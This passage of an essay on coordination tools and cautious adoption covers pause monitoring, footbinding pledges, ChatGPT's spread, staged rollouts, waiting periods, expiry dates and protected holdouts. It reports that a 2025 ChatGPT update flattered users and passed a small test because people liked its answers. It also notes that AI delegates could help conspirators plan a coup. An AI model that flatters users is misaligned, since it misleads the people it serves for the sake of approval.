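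Better monitoring could deter companies from breaking an agreed pause. Suppose a company that secretly breaks the pause gains 20 units if it isn't caught and loses 50 if it is. With a 10% chance of detection, cheating gains 13 units on average. If better monitoring raises that chance to 40%, cheating loses 8 units on average. Rivals who would all prefer to pause, but don't trust one another, could then do so.

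Agreements can also help people abandon a harmful practice, as the end of footbinding in China suggests. Families had bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly because no family could stop alone without harming its daughter's chances of marriage. From the late nineteenth century, reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Dingxian, a rural district south of Beijing, nearly every girl had bound feet in the 1880s, but by about 1919 almost no young girls did. The political scientist Gerry Mackie credits the pledges with much of this change. Other researchers give more credit to cheap factory cloth, which left families with less reason to keep girls sitting at home to spin and weave. If Mackie is right, conditional promises can end a tradition that conformity had protected, and AI could make such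 promises easier to organize.

This reply is a serious one, and it is why Forethought expects some coordination technology to be beneficial on balance. Forethought also warns that companies could use these tools to collude against the public, and that a small group could use them to plan a coup. Conspirators now need many people, any of whom might talk, and AI delegates could reduce that risk by letting them involve fewer people. A successful coup could remove a society's means of correcting its other mistakes.

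How many participants an agreement to wait needs depends on the hazard. If a policy can harm only the society that adopts it, a few societies that wait are enough to preserve a comparison and a way back. If any one of twenty governments could release a hazard that reaches everyone, all twenty need to agree to wait. An agreement to adopt something usually needs only enough people to pass the threshold for adoption. Coordination tools may therefore help least with the worst global hazards, unless they get the most optimistic government to join.

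### The spread of AI itself

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by July 2025 about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, used it every week. People in most countries took up AI chatbots within the same few years, before anyone could know how the tools would affect children's education or workers' skills. Adoption was nearly synchronized without any coordination technology. The benefits were obvious at once and ChatGPT was free to try, so little kept adoption below the threshold needed for it to spread.

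Italy briefly became a holdout when its privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Because the block was so short and many Italians appear to have got around it, we can learn little from it about effects that take a decade. China isn't a good comparison either, because people there use chatbots made by Chinese companies, even though ChatGPT isn't officially available.

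Adoption this fast is unusual by the standard of Acemoglu and Lensman's model. With the numbers they chose for illustration, a cautious planner would let only 3 to 5% of the economy adopt a possibly disastrous technology in the first 20 years. Gans's model supports faster adoption when people can discover the harms only through use and can still reverse course.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Complaints spread within days, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Having so many users helped to reveal the fault, and OpenAI could return to the older version. A slow decline in people's ability to write or judge for themselves would not produce such a burst of complaints. It would also be harder to reverse, because a profession that had stopped training beginners would need years to recover, even if its members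 stopped using chatbots immediately.

### Stages, waiting periods, expiry dates and holdouts

*Staged rollout* introduces a change to some groups before others. In 1997 Mexico launched a programme that paid poor rural families who sent their children to school and to health clinics. In a trial of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random received the money from 1998, and the other 186 had to wait more than a year longer. School enrolment rose faster in the first group, the programme survived a change of government, and other countries copied it. The drawback was that poor families in the second group went without the money while they waited.

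In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers worldwide and crashed about 8.5 million computers before it could withdraw the file. It then promised to release such updates in stages. But a staged release reveals only the harms that somebody measures. OpenAI first tested its flattering update on a small share of users, and the results looked good because people liked the answers. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

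The best evidence for *mandatory delays* comes from cases where one person might do something irreversible on impulse. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that American laws that make buyers wait a few days for a handgun reduce gun homicides by about 17%. Governments act less impulsively, and waiting a few days would reveal nothing about a policy whose harm takes 20 years to appear. For such a policy, a government could wait for a result, such as the end of a trial elsewhere, instead of a set date.

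*Expiry dates* make legislators choose again after they have seen some results. Britain abolished the death penalty for murder in 1965 for a trial period of five years, and Parliament made the change permanent in 1969. But an expiry date can become a formality. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing one of the others, which let the government demand business records, until that power lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates also help little if the country has meanwhile lost the means to go back. AI might weaken expiry dates further by making renewals easier to draft, or strengthen them by giving legislators a fuller review of the law's results.

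*Protected holdouts* are places or groups that a society deliberately lets keep an old practice. They are hard to sustain because the holdouts bear the burden and everyone else shares the benefit. Farming offers a fairly close test. In 1996, when American farmers began planting cotton engineered to kill insects, regulators required them to keep some ordinary cotton too. Insects that survived on the ordinary cotton mated with the few that had become resistant, which slowed the spread of resistance. In Arizona the engineered cotton kept killing the pink bollworm, a major pest, for more than a decade. India had a similar requirement, but many farmers ignored it, and resistant bollworms spread widely. Growing seasons and cotton varieties also differed between the two places, so the ordinary cotton may not fully explain the difference in resistance.

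A government could pay communities to stay out of a new policy, or guarantee that people who preferred the old arrangement could keep it. Most holdouts would have to be volunteers, because it would be hard to justify denying people something that may well help them. Volunteers might differ from everyone else in ways that made it less reliable to compare them with people under the new policy. But they could still preserve the old arrangement so that others could return to it. Backup copies made a similar recovery possible in 2015, when researchers who had lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew copies of its seeds from a vault in the Norwegian Arctic. They regrew the crops in Lebanon and Morocco, and two years later they began sending fresh seeds back to the vault.
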